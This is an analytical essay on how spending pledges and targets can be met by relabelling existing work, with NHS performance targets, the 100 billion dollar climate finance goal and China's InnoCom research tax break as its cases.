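# Writing verifiable commitments that cannot be met by relabelling existing work

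## How a promise can be kept by renaming old work

A verifiable commitment is a promise that someone other than the promiser can check. Governments and companies often express these promises as amounts, such as a sum for poorer countries, a share of a budget for research, or a proportion of patients who wait less than four hours. Someone has to decide what counts towards these amounts. A promiser who makes that decision alone can often reach the figure by relabelling, which means reporting work it was already doing, or was doing for another purpose, as work towards the commitment.

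Suppose a company spends 10 units of money a year on work it calls safety and 30 on general testing. It promises to spend 20 a year on safety. Over the next year it reclassifies 10 units of testing as safety and reports that it now spends 20, although its staff do the same work as before. An accountant who accepted the company's categories would sign off on the figure as correct.

### The arithmetic

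Let R be the activity that the company reports. It has three parts: b, the work that the company already counted as safety; m, other work that it renames; and n, new work. So

R = b + m + n

The company keeps its promise when R reaches the target T, and it can do that with no new work (n = 0) whenever b + m is at least T. Here b = 10, m = 10 and T = 20. The company had 30 units of testing it could rename, so it could have met any target up to 40 without new work. Raising the target helps only once T exceeds everything that could plausibly go under the name.

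Drafters have a separate tool for each part of the sum. A baseline removes b by counting only activity above a stated amount at a stated date. If the company promises 20 units above the 10 it spent last year, the old 10 no longer count, but the company can still rename 20 units of testing as safety work. A classification rule limits m by stating which activities belong to the promised category and where doubtful ones go. If the rule puts general testing outside safety, m falls to zero.

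| Wording of the promise | Condition | Cheapest way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 20 on safety | b + m + n ≥ 20 | Rename 10 of testing; n = 0 |
| Spend 20 on safety above last year's 10 | m + n ≥ 20 | Rename 20 of testing; n = 0 |
| Spend 20 on safety, general testing not included | b + n ≥ 20 | n = 10 |
| Spend 20 on safety above last year's 10, general testing not included | n ≥ 20 | n = 20 |

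The two tools depend on each other more than the table suggests. Last year's figure is 10 only under last year's definition. If the company wants to count testing as safety this year, a careful drafter applies the same definition to last year, which raises the baseline to 40, and the company gains nothing by renaming. Relabelling works only if the definition widens between the date of the baseline and the date of the report. A fixed definition prevents it, whether wide or narrow, although under a wide one the company could keep its promise by doing more testing without adding any safety work.

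That leaves n, which the last row of the table treats as easy to recognise. Suppose that, with both tools in place, the company starts 20 more units of real safety work after it signs. Its board had approved 12 of them before anyone proposed the promise, and it makes room for 5 by cutting testing from 30 to 25. How much of this is new depends on the new-activity test, the rule for deciding what counts as new. Under a start-date test, any work that began after a given day counts, so all 20 units pass. Under a counterfactual test, only work that would not have happened without the commitment counts, so only the 8 units that the board had not already approved pass. A net-increase test compares totals before and after, in this case for safety and testing together. That total rose from 40 to 55, so 15 units count as new.

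The word "additional" does not settle which answer is meant, because it can mean beyond the baseline or beyond the counterfactual. All 20 of the company's units go beyond the baseline, but only 8 go beyond the counterfactual. Dates are easy to check, and a company can easily meet a date requirement with work it had already planned. The counterfactual is closest to what the public wants to know, but nobody can observe it, and the board minutes that would help an outsider estimate it are in the company's files. Carbon-offset rules still rely on the counterfactual, while the American hydrogen tax credit relies more on dates.

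### Four ways to comply without doing more

Someone who makes a promise and wants credit for keeping it without extra effort can count existing work, rename other work, change how the work is measured, or move effort from somewhere else.

A promise can be kept by counting existing work if that work already meets the target, or nearly does. NATO may have set such a target. In 2025 its members agreed to spend 3.5 percent of GDP on core defence and up to 1.5 percent on related purposes, including critical infrastructure, networks and civil preparedness. Ahead of the alliance's 2026 summit, the Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* pointed out that NATO had given no further detail on what belongs in the smaller figure, and urged a goal "neither unattainable nor already met". NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reported that 17 members were expected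 to meet the 1.5 percent guideline that year, nine years before the deadline, while five were expected to meet the 3.5 percent one. Some of the 17 may well have raised their spending since the pledge, but the count can't show whether they did, because governments were paying for ports, power grids and networks long before it.

The same pledge gives governments a reason to rename spending. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which keeps its own count of military spending, sees a risk that the line between military and "defence- and security-related" spending will blur. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Sipri Report* quotes the institute's example of where that could lead, which is Italy's reported attempt in 2025 to count the cost of a bridge to Sicily as military spending.

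From 2001 the government gave health bodies in England an annual star rating based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers of badly rated bodies risked being sacked. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected evidence of how the bodies responded. One target gave hospitals 12 hours to get an emergency patient into a bed. Staff met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

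Changing the yardstick leaves b, m and n the same but changes the measure outsiders judge them against. With a percentage, this usually means changing the denominator, the total that the percentage is a share of. If the invented company spends 100 units in all and promises 20 percent to safety, its existing 10 units fall well short. If it reads "spending" as "research spending", and that comes to 50, the same 10 units are 20 percent. AI companies sometimes promise a share of their compute, meaning the use of AI chips, counted in chip-hours. The total might then cover one year or several, and it might include only the training of new models or everything the chips do.

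The English ambulance target shows how much the meaning of such a total can vary without anyone cheating. Ambulance trusts, the public bodies that run the service, had to reach 75 percent of "Category A" (immediately life-threatening) calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood report that the proportion of emergency calls logged as Category A ranged from under 10 percent in some trusts to over 50 percent in others, so two trusts that both reported 75 percent could have done very different things. That variation looks like the result of a loose definition. But in a third of trusts, inspectors also found evidence that someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. A tighter definition would not have prevented that, and catching it requires checking the call records.

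Diversion means doing new work on the promised activity by cutting other valuable work. It is the hardest of the four to object to, because the new work is real. The invented company could cut testing from 30 to 20 and move the staff to safety. Then n = 10, R = 20, the report is honest, and the total is still 40. The count leaves out whatever the company loses by testing less. Bevan and Hood's gravest example is a case of diversion. A large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

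Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) had already explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why one measured number tends to have this effect. They studied an employer who pays someone to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good speaking and writing in favour of what the tests cover. In the central version of the model, the worker cares only about pay and the total time worked, not how that time is split between tasks. The worker will therefore do both tasks only if an extra hour on each earns the same. If the employer can't measure the second task, that task earns the worker nothing, so any reward for the first task leads the worker to spend every hour on the first.

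Their first proposition applies this to a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The best contract then pays a flat sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk. The result holds only if the builder will willingly do some work without a bonus, and if attention to one task takes attention away from the other. If the two tasks make each other easier, there is a stronger case for rewarding the measurable one.

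Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about pay, so applying their argument to public pledges is an inference. It seems a fair one, because praise and blame for a single published figure affect a company much as a bonus affects a teacher. The easiest way to add 10 units of safety work is often to take 10 units from neighbouring work that nobody counts. A net-increase test detects this only if its total includes that neighbouring work.

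### Why it happens without bad faith

Most relabelling doesn't require anyone to lie. The party that makes a promise usually also reports on whether it was kept. Verification means that someone else checks this self-report, with access to the records behind it. In the English health service, much of the data for the star ratings came from the bodies being rated, and nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood call this gap the "audit hole". The checks that were made give some idea of how often misreporting was deliberate. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public auditor, made spot checks at 41 trusts. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, and evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three.

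Outsiders see only R, not its parts. Bevan and Hood describe four situations that a ministry cannot tell apart when a hospital reports success. All may be well, or the hospital may have met the target at the expense of things nobody measures, met it literally while defeating its purpose, or missed it and hidden the fact. Researchers with the right records can sometimes separate the parts of a total, as economists did for Chinese firms that claimed a tax break for research, but people reading a press release cannot.

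England's NHS waiting list was falling in 2026, as ministers had promised, but there was a dispute over whether this was because hospitals were treating more patients or taking more names off the list. In the King's Fund's *NHS performance stats show tireless work of staff to improve patient outcomes* (2026), the health charity's chief executive, Sarah Woolnough, noted a record fall of 87,000 between October and November 2025 with no significant rise in hospital activity. She suspected the cause was "validation", which means checking the list and removing people who should not be on it. Paul, in *NHS 'removing patients from waiting lists'*, a report for the broadcaster LBC, adds that hospitals receive £33 for each patient they remove through validation. NHS England, which runs the service, replied that record numbers of appointments, tests and scans explained the fall, and that the number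 of removals had been stable for three years. Both accounts may be partly true. The total falls by one whether a hospital removes a patient who has recovered, which is good housekeeping, or one who never received the letter about their place on the list, which is a failure of care.

Vague terms make the difficulty worse because they have several honest readings. Suppose an engineer at the invented company checks whether the product crashes under heavy use. If the customers are hospitals, this can reasonably be called safety work, and a manager who is 10 units short in December has more reason to call it that. Military budgets have the same problem on a larger scale. According to SOFX's *SIPRI Flags NATO Accounting Gap as Global Military Spending Hits Record* (2026), NATO says all 32 members met its older target of 2 percent of GDP in 2025, while SIPRI counts 23. A SIPRI researcher, Jade Guiberteau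 Ricard, spoke of a strong political incentive and "potentially" of inflated figures. NATO and SIPRI also define military spending differently, so the gap of nine countries does not prove inflation.

Even weak pressure can lead to relabelling. New Zealand set a six-hour limit for emergency departments but tied no formal payments to it and gave its health boards far more independence than English trusts had. *Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020) discusses a study by Tenbensel and colleagues that found widespread gaming in at least four of those boards. Staff moved patients, on paper, to short-stay units that "existed only in name". Hamblin and Shuker attribute this to staff seeing the target as remote from good care, rather than to greed. Such staff meet the target in the easiest way so that they can spend their effort on what they believe matters locally. This is how people whom Bevan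 and Hood would class as "honest triers" become "reactive gamers".

There is good evidence on the other side. *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) studied the four-hour limit for emergency departments, using data from all 155 English hospital trusts. Waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and the study found no evidence of gaming or of what it calls effort substitution, which is close to diversion. Bevan and Hood, by contrast, admit that their evidence of gaming came to light haphazardly. Patient surveys suggest a way to reconcile the two. In 2004/05 the official share of patients seen within four hours reached 96 percent, but only 77 percent of patients said that this was their experience, up from 69 percent two years earlier. Patients' memories are imprecise, but the most likely reading is that n was well above zero and R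 still overstated it.

There is less agreement on the remedy. Bevan and Hood want an independent body to audit performance data, random visits, and some uncertainty about when and how inspectors will measure. Hamblin and Shuker accept that such checks have a role but warn that collecting data about data collection is expensive, and they would rather have the centre and local services agree on the aims together. That may suit a ministry and its hospitals, which at least nominally want the same thing. It seems less likely to work between a company and the public, because they did not write the promise together and the public will not see the accounts unless the text gives someone the right to inspect them.

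## The 100 billion dollar climate finance goal: "new and additional" with no baseline

At the UN climate summit in Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries set themselves the goal of mobilising 100 billion dollars a year by 2020 to help poorer countries cut emissions and cope with climate change. "Mobilising" covers grants and loans from governments and development banks, as well as the private investment that public money attracts. Governments later extended the goal to 2025.

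In the Copenhagen text, "new and additional" describes a smaller sum, approaching 30 billion dollars for 2010 to 2012, so some donors have argued that they owed new money only for the first 30 billion. Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi (2021) reject that reading in *Is Climate Finance Towards $100 Billion "New and Additional"?*, noting that UN climate agreements have attached the condition to finance since 1992 and that most countries and observers take it to cover the 100 billion too. *That's Not New Money* (Hattle and Nordbo, 2022), a report for the charity CARE, traces the phrase to a 1989 UN resolution. A UN finance committee has since listed eight possible definitions, but governments have not agreed on any.

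The promise had a target and a deadline but no baseline. Nobody had written down how much climate finance donors were already giving in 2009, or whether that amount counted towards the 100 billion.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles aid statistics, has tracked the goal since 2015. Donors missed the 2020 deadline, reaching 83.3 billion dollars that year. According to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal for third consecutive year* (2026), they reached 115.9 billion in 2022, 132.8 billion in 2023 and 136.7 billion in 2024.

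### Who decides what counts

Those totals are based on self-reports. Most of the public money comes from ordinary aid budgets, and each government uses its own criteria for what counts as a climate project. Carbon Brief's *COP29* lists cases in which countries reported money for fossil fuels and airports as climate finance, which the UN rules allow.

Most donors calculate their climate finance using the Rio markers, a system of labels that the OECD created for another purpose. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* (2024), based partly on interviews with the officials who do the reporting, explains the system. Officials mark a project "principal" if climate is fundamental to its design, which implies that it would not have gone ahead otherwise. They mark it "significant" if its documents state a climate aim but it would have gone ahead anyway. All other projects get a zero. The government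 then multiplies each project's cost by a fixed percentage, which is 100 percent for principal projects everywhere except Switzerland, which uses 85, and ranges from 30 to 100 percent for significant projects.

Suppose a donor spends 50 million dollars on irrigation, and the project documents mention helping farmers to withstand drought. If the donor counts 40 percent of the cost of "significant" projects, it reports 20 million dollars of climate finance. If it counts the full cost, it reports 50 million. When Development Initiatives asked officials how they had chosen their percentage, common answers were that it seemed a reasonable approximation or matched what other donors used.

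Some countries, including Britain and the United States, estimate the climate share of each project instead. That is more precise, but it takes more work and is hard for outsiders to check, because donors don't have to publish the share they used.

The labels leave a lot to judgement. From 2013 to 2016, Sweden, Denmark and Japan gave general funding to the International Union for Conservation of Nature. Sweden marked its funding "principal" for adaptation to climate change, Denmark "significant" and Japan "zero". In 2022, nearly 40 percent of the money that donors marked as principally for cutting emissions went to railways. The label implies that those railways would not exist without a climate motive, which is hard to believe because the donor countries had been paying for railways for years.

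Development Initiatives also describes a study by Toetzke and colleagues, who sorted 1,500 aid projects by hand and trained a language model on the result. Applied to the descriptions of all the other projects, the model identified a climate link in about 68 percent of those that donors had marked principal, but in only 19 percent of Japan's. Some of the rest may be real climate projects with poor descriptions, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between Japan and Canada, where the figure was around 90 percent.

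The OECD reviews the markers and can point out errors, but it cannot correct them, and it does not publish its line-by-line assessments. A Danish audit suggests that giving the OECD stronger powers would not be enough. The audit's reviewers examined climate aid from 2016 to 2018 and disagreed with the original marker on more than half of the commitments, sometimes because officials had missed a climate project and sometimes because they had wrongly claimed one. Denmark had followed the OECD's guidance, so the problem was the rule itself.

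The total also depends on the counting method. The OECD counts a loan at its face value, although the borrower has to pay it back, and loans made up 67 percent of public climate finance in 2024. The charity Oxfam counts roughly the part of a loan that amounts to a gift, and also corrects for projects whose climate content looks exaggerated. For 2018, Hattle and Nordbo report, Oxfam counted 19 to 22.5 billion dollars of public climate finance and the OECD 61.6 billion. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Short Changed 2024 update CSNA Estimate Methodology Note* (2024) adds that generous counting of loans gives donors a reason to lend rather than give.

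### A starting point that nobody recorded

The records for 2009 are poor. Between then and 2022, the share of country-to-country aid with a climate marker rose from 7 to 27 percent. At face value, climate aid grew about fivefold, from 4.5 to 22.4 billion dollars, counting 40 percent of the funding for projects marked "significant".

In 2009, however, officials had not checked 37.4 billion dollars of aid for climate relevance. By 2021 that had fallen to 4.0 billion. Some of the unchecked projects plainly belonged in the category, such as one for "reforestation for renewable energy in Rwanda". Development Initiatives recalculated the totals by assuming that the unchecked aid contained the same mix of projects as the rest. This raised the starting figure to 8.9 billion and the final one to 24.1 billion, a little under threefold growth. The new labels may well be more accurate than the old ones,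 but the reported growth is still overstated because the definition in use widened over the period.

Development Initiatives tried a second correction to Britain's figures. It trained a model on the foreign ministry's 2022 decisions about what counted as climate finance, then applied the model to earlier years. The ministry had tagged 85 percent of the 2022 projects that the model identified as climate finance, but only 56 percent of the 2011 projects. By the 2022 standard, the ministry's climate finance had grown by 7 percent since 2016, compared with 34 percent in the official figures. The 7 percent is rough because a model trained on recent documents may misclassify older ones, but the direction fits the other evidence.

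### Additional to what?

Even a perfect rule for classifying aid as climate finance would not have settled whether "additional" meant more than donors gave before the pledge or more than they would have given without it.

None of the published estimates measures how much donors would have given without the goal. The United States has told the UN that the goal probably raised more money than there would have been otherwise. That may be true, but the climate markers are a hint to the contrary. The vast majority of the growth in climate-marked aid came from projects that donors marked "significant", which by definition means they would have funded them anyway. The climate component of these projects may still be new, and a donor might have added it because of the pledge.

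Donors have mostly avoided the question by choosing their own definition. In Igoe (2020), *Is climate finance diverting from development assistance?*, Rachael Calleja of the Center for Global Development reports that more than half of the countries that owe climate finance use a definition under which any climate finance counts as new and additional. Australia instead calls its money new because it comes from new budget appropriations, according to Devex's *Climate funding what you need to know about the data*. Parliaments usually vote on budgets every year, so this test excludes very little.

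Choosing a baseline year does not settle the matter either. The Center for Global Development's *How Much Climate ODA Is New and Additional?* compares climate finance reported in 2021 with the growth in aid since 2009. About 46 billion dollars of the 2021 finance came from official development assistance (ODA), the formal name for aid, with 37 billion coming directly from donor governments and about 9 billion through development banks. The comparison counts only the kinds of aid that could pay for climate projects, leaving out items such as administration and housing refugees in donor countries. That aid rose by 40 billion dollars, from 103 to 143 billion.

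- Measured in dollars, growth was 143 − 103 = 40 billion. If every dollar of it went to climate, 40 of the 46 billion was new, or close to 90 percent.
- Measured as a share of the donors' national income, aid of this kind was about 0.25 percent in both years. Growth was zero, so none of the 46 billion was new.

Both methods use 2009 as the baseline, but the first keeps it fixed while the second lets it grow with the economy. The think tank's author prefers the second, because under the first a donor can claim to be adding money while giving away a shrinking share of its income. The second is also a little closer to a counterfactual, assuming donors would have kept giving the same share without the pledge, which is a guess about politics. The 90 percent is a ceiling, because it treats all the growth in aid as climate money and because the 46 billion is a low estimate.

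### What the estimates compare

Other researchers have made similar comparisons, and their results look contradictory until one sees what each of them compared.

Mitchell and colleagues ignored climate labels and looked at total development finance, which would have risen by at least the amount of reported climate finance if donors had really added it to what they gave before. Aid, payments to multilateral bodies and less generous flows such as export credits rose by 29 billion dollars, from 178 billion in 2009 to 207 billion in 2018. They added 14.6 billion of private investment, assuming it had been zero in 2009, for a total increase of 43.6 billion. Reported climate finance was 78.9 billion, so 35.3 billion of it, or 45 percent, could not have been new. Most of their choices favour the donors, such as not adjusting for inflation and counting 7.5 billion dollars of extra spending on refugees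 inside donor countries as growth.

Hattle and Nordbo also arrive at 45 percent, but as the share that was new. They looked only at public climate finance, which totalled 220 billion dollars from 2011 to 2018, and found that 99 billion of it was new when they compared each country with its own 2009 level. A stricter test counts only money above the old UN target of giving 0.7 percent of national income as aid, and by that test 14 billion, or 6 percent, was new. Most donors have never met the 0.7 percent target, so the stricter test measures them against an earlier promise rather than what they had given or were likely to give.

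The two studies disagree about the United States. Mitchell and colleagues calculate that it provided 2.4 billion dollars less in 2018 than in 2009, while Hattle and Nordbo count 14.6 billion of its 16.8 billion dollars of climate finance as new. A fall in export credits probably explains much of the difference. Mitchell and colleagues subtracted it from increases elsewhere, while Hattle and Nordbo compared aid only with aid. Hattle and Nordbo's test also favours countries that report little climate finance. France reported twice as much as the United States, but by their count only 4 percent of it was new.

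The most widely quoted estimate of how much climate finance was taken from existing aid is about 27 billion dollars. It comes from Gabbatiss (2024), *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by 'relabelling existing aid'*, a Carbon Brief article that uses analysis by the Center for Global Development. The article opens by describing 94.2 billion dollars as an increase in public climate funds, but later explains that this was all public climate finance in 2022, the first year in which donors met the goal. Subtracting the 67.2 billion by which overall aid had grown since 2009 leaves 27 billion. That growth includes aid for Ukraine and refugee housing, so the amount taken from existing aid may be higher.

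| Estimate | Climate finance examined | Compared with | Most that could be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Global Development | 46bn funded from aid, 2021 | Growth in aid since 2009, as a share of income | 0% |
| Center for Global Development | 46bn funded from aid, 2021 | Growth in aid since 2009, in dollars | about 90% |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 78.9bn, public and private, 2018 | Growth in all development finance since 2009 | 55% |
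| Hattle and Nordbo | 220bn public, 2011–2018 | Each country's 2009 level | 45% |
| Hattle and Nordbo | 220bn public, 2011–2018 | 0.7% of national income | 6% |
| Gabbatiss | 94.2bn public, 2022 | Growth in aid since 2009 | 71% |

Measured growth in climate funding depends on whether single years or multi-year averages are compared. In *Where has the money come from to finance rising climate ambition?*, a paper from the London think tank ODI, Miller, Roger and colleagues (2023) calculated the growth in donors' direct funding both ways. It was 24.1 billion dollars when they compared 2019 with 2009, but 10.5 billion when they compared the average of 2015 to 2019 with the average of 2009 to 2014. Aid varies from year to year, so a donor that could choose its method afterwards could more than double its apparent effort. Miller and colleagues nonetheless agree with the Center for Global Development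 that total funding grew too slowly for all the reported climate finance to be new.

### Where the money came from

If much of the money was not new, donors must have cut other spending or relabelled it as climate finance. The Center for Global Development's author concludes that donors are "considerably stripping" money from development projects. Miller and colleagues dispute this, at least for 2009 to 2019.

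The study compared climate finance with total funding in 38 sectors, such as health, education and energy. If donors had paid for climate projects by cutting schools, education funding should have tended to fall when climate finance rose. The study found no systematic pattern of this kind. Energy and transport accounted for 56 cents of each extra dollar of climate finance from governments and 74 cents of each extra dollar from development banks, while total funding for those sectors stayed fairly flat. Development banks reported 8.3 billion dollars more climate finance for transport in 2019 than in 2009, but their total transport funding rose by 0.4 billion. They reported 8.5 billion more for energy, but their total energy funding fell.

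Miller and colleagues offer three explanations for a rising climate share in a flat total. Donors may have "repurposed" money, for example from connecting villages to the grid to closing coal plants. They may have "realigned" it, so that the same villages get solar power instead of diesel. Or they may have "rebadged" it, meaning they relabelled it. The sector totals look the same in all three cases. Joe Thwaites of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, says in the Carbon Brief article that moving money away from fossil fuels may be a good kind of diversion.

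The finding seems sound within its limits, but the think tank labelled the paper "emerging analysis" and warned that it had not gone through the usual checks. The data also stop in 2019. In 2022 direct climate aid rose by 6.5 billion dollars while other direct development aid fell, which looks much more like the diversion that Miller and colleagues did not find in the earlier data. A flat education budget can also be a loss if donors would otherwise have raised it. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that donors had cut health and education on a large scale by 2019, but it does not show that those sectors lost nothing.

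Evidence from Development Initiatives shows that several countries now count all their railway spending as climate finance, whereas they used to count a smaller share. Had they always counted all of it, the reported growth since 2010 would be about 850 million dollars smaller. That part of the growth could have happened without any change to the railways themselves. Together with the British back-test, this suggests that some of the shift in energy and transport was relabelling, though nobody has been able to say how much.

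### Does the label matter if aid grows?

Some people in the aid world think the argument over whether climate finance is additional is irrelevant. A solar plant in Kenya brings both electricity and lower emissions, and they care more about the total sum going to poor countries than about whether it is counted as climate finance or development aid.

This argument has some merit, but it works only if the total grows. Between 2009 and 2018, Mitchell and colleagues' broad total, which includes private investment, grew by 24 percent in dollars but fell slightly as a share of the donors' income, to 0.45 percent. The argument also leads to a stricter test than its supporters may intend. If only the total matters, the sensible promise is a net increase in it, which outsiders could check from published accounts without reading project files. Mitchell and colleagues applied roughly this test, and the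 donors failed it.

Labels also affect which countries look generous. One estimate of fair shares put Japan's at 6.0 billion dollars a year and Britain's at 2.9 billion. By their own reports, Japan gave well over its share and Britain gave less than half of its share. But Japan counted the full value of projects that were only partly about climate and gave most of its money as loans, while Britain counted more cautiously and gave nearly all of its money as grants. A government that reports honestly under a vague definition can look worse than one that doesn't, which gives it a reason to loosen its own rules.

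### The 300 billion dollar goal

In November 2024, governments at the Baku climate summit adopted a successor goal for 2026 to 2035, which commits developed countries to lead in mobilising at least 300 billion dollars a year by 2035. Mitchell and colleagues had asked the UN to start by measuring finance against the 2009 baseline, and Development Initiatives had pressed for one common definition.

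Governments did not agree on a definition. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, a commentary from a European network of campaign groups on the figures published in May 2026, notes that there is still no universally agreed definition or accounting method. Most developing countries want a definition, but several developed countries have told the UN that they would not currently adopt one. Harjeet Singh, a climate campaigner quoted by Gabbatiss, thinks these developed countries prefer the ambiguity.

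The higher figure offers some protection, because rich countries gave a total of 186 billion dollars in official aid in 2021 and so could not reach 300 billion by renaming aid alone. But they promised to "mobilise" the money, a word that under the old goal also covered development bank loans and private investment, which are larger and harder to trace. Eurodad attributes the recent growth in climate finance to those two sources, not to direct public funding.

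The summit in Antalya in November 2026 didn't settle the definition either. It ended two days late, after a dispute over fossil fuels, without adopting its main political text, the proposed "Antalya Pact". Governments did adopt rules for a work programme on climate finance that will run through 2027 and 2028. Libnanews' *COP31* lists the terms as written comments by 28 February 2027, workshops, and reviews in November of 2027 and 2028. The terms include no new sum, and the text states that the work does not prejudge how countries carry out the existing goal. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the Third World Network, which generally sides with developing countries, calls the adopted decisions weak and blames resistance from developed countries.

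The OECD plans to publish its last report on the 100 billion dollar goal, covering 2025, in 2027. *Wealthy countries' climate finance hit record high in 2024, OECD says* (Abnett, 2026) reports that the 2025 figures could show a drop. The UN finance committee's first report on the 300 billion goal is due in 2028, the year the work programme ends, so the committee may have to measure progress before governments have agreed what to count.

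## A Chinese tax break for research: relabelling measured

Researchers who studied climate finance could tell that donors had relabelled some of their aid, but not how much. Economists have measured relabelling under a Chinese tax break for companies that spend on research and development ("research" for short). In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. They estimated that, among firms that raised their reported research to qualify, almost a quarter of the research they reported was relabelled.

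### The tax break

The scheme, called InnoCom, taxes the profits of "high-tech" firms at 15 percent. To qualify, a firm must meet a threshold for research intensity, which is its research spending as a share of its sales. Before 2008 the threshold was 5 percent for every firm. Chinese-owned firms that did not qualify paid 33 percent tax, while foreign-owned firms paid between 15 and 24 percent. In 2008 the government introduced a standard rate of 25 percent for both groups and made the threshold depend on the firm's size.

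| Annual sales | Research spending needed, as a share of sales |
|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million) | 6% |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% |
| Over 200 million yuan (about $30 million) | 3% |

The 15 percent rate applies to all of the firm's profit, so a large firm that raises its research spending from 2.9 to 3 percent of sales cuts its tax bill by two-fifths. Economists call such a sudden jump a notch.

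Firms must also earn 60 percent of their sales from high-tech products, have graduates make up 30 percent of their staff and pass a special audit. Chen and colleagues consider the product rule easy to manipulate and the staffing rule hard to check, but meeting them still costs money. Among large firms that could have raised their research to the threshold, between 50 and 64 percent did not.

### A firm just below the threshold

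Suppose a firm has sales of 1,000 million yuan and a taxable profit of 100 million. It spends 20 million, or 2 percent of sales, on research and 60 million on other administrative costs such as office salaries and travel. If it reported 30 million in research spending, its tax bill would fall from 25 million to 15 million.

The firm could start 10 million of new research. Instead it starts 3 million and moves 7 million of office salaries into the research account. In the earlier arithmetic, b = 20, n = 3 and m = 7, so it reports R = 30.

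| Million yuan | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reported research | 20 | 30 |
| Other administrative costs | 60 | 53 |
| Both together | 80 | 83 |

Reported research rose by half (first row), while other administrative costs fell from 6 to 5.3 percent of sales (second row). That fall shows that existing costs were renamed as research.

### How the renaming shows up

The economists first checked whether firms were responding to the tax break. They counted how many firms reported each level of research intensity in 2011 and found clusters at 3, 4 and 6 percent. Small firms clustered only at 6 percent, medium firms only at 4 and large firms only at 3. In 2006 and 2007, under the old rule, the only cluster was at 5 percent. Before 2008, large foreign-owned firms already paid low tax and did not cluster anywhere. Afterwards they clustered at 3 percent. It is hard to think of a business reason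 for this pattern other than the tax break.

To estimate the tax break's effect, Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the firms well away from each threshold and used it to predict how many firms would have been near the threshold without the tax break. They compared this prediction with the actual numbers, including the clusters, and estimated that in 2011 the tax break raised reported research by 25 percent among large firms in the affected range, 17 percent among medium ones and 10 percent among small ones.

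A cluster looks the same whether firms did more research or renamed other spending. Chinese accounting treats research as a subcategory of administrative expenses, and tax returns show both. To separate real research from relabelling, the economists compared each firm's other administrative expenses with its sales. On average, this ratio dropped abruptly at each threshold, by 0.8 percent of sales for large firms, 1.3 percent for medium ones and 1.4 percent for small ones. For large firms, the drop equals about 26 percent of the research spending they needed to qualify. Away from the thresholds, the ratio did not differ systematically.

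They then checked for other kinds of manipulation:

- A firm might invent purchases, but China's value-added tax gives the authorities invoices from both buyer and seller, which makes this difficult.
- A firm might understate its sales to raise its research intensity, but average sales did not dip at the thresholds.
- A firm might take the money from other accounts, but costs outside the administrative category showed no response.

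Tax officials and company executives also pointed to administrative expenses in conversations. So did the financial controllers of large firms, in interviews the economists mention in their VoxEU summary.

The drop could still have an innocent cause. A firm might really have cut its office budget to pay for research, which would be diversion. Or it might always have done some research but started recording it separately only when the tax break rewarded doing so. Chen and colleagues re-estimated their results assuming that a quarter of the drop came from such real changes, and most of the estimates barely differed. If the true share were much higher, their estimate of relabelling would be too high.

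### From the drop to 24.2 percent

Firms choose whether to join the scheme, and those that join differ from those that don't, so the size of the drop does not directly give the amount of relabelling. The economists built a model in which each firm weighs the tax saving against the cost of research, the cost of certification and the risk of punishment for misreporting. They simulated 30,000 firms and adjusted the model until it reproduced the clusters, the drop in administrative expenses and the higher productivity of firms that did more research. They used data on large firms, which account for more than 80 percent of research spending.

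In the fitted model, firms relabelled an average of 24.2 percent of their reported research, ranging from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. Firms with few promising research projects relabelled the most. Relabelling a small share cost little, but the cost rose steeply as the share grew.

The 24.2 percent is a share of all the research spending these firms reported, including research they were already doing. Relabelling made up a larger share of the increase. The invented firm is close to the model's typical firm, whose real research rose by about 16 percent. It relabelled 7 million of the 30 million it reported, or 23 percent, but that 7 million was 70 percent of the 10 million it added. The figure also doesn't describe all Chinese research, because in the model a firm that would have passed the threshold anyway has no reason to relabel.

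The first version of the paper, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) released under the same title, gave a higher estimate of relabelling, 30.3 percent. Its summary called this "about 30%" of the *increase* in research, although the model measured a share of the total. A revision that Chen and colleagues released in October 2020 already gave 24.2 percent. The most likely reason for the change is that the economists altered what the model had to match. In 2018 they fitted it partly to separate estimates of how the tax break had changed research, administrative expenses and productivity, which were their least precise inputs. The published version uses the drop in administrative expenses at the threshold directly. The 2018 paper also estimated more roughly, without the model, that 37 percent of the increase among large firms in 2009 was relabelling. The estimate of about a quarter of the total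 is therefore reasonably secure, but the share of the increase is much less certain.

The tax break did produce real research. Chen and colleagues estimated that doubling real research raises a firm's productivity, its output from given inputs, by 9 percent. The 2018 version estimated 9.8 percent, and earlier studies of other countries had found between 2 and 17 percent. Relabelling an office salary as research does not raise productivity, so an economist who took the reported figures at face value would underestimate how much Chinese research raises it.

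### When a threshold beats a credit

Many governments subsidise research through a tax credit, which pays back a fixed proportion of what a firm spends on research. Chen and colleagues used their model to compare InnoCom with a simplified version of the American credit, which pays 20 percent of research spending above a base amount that depends on the firm's past spending.

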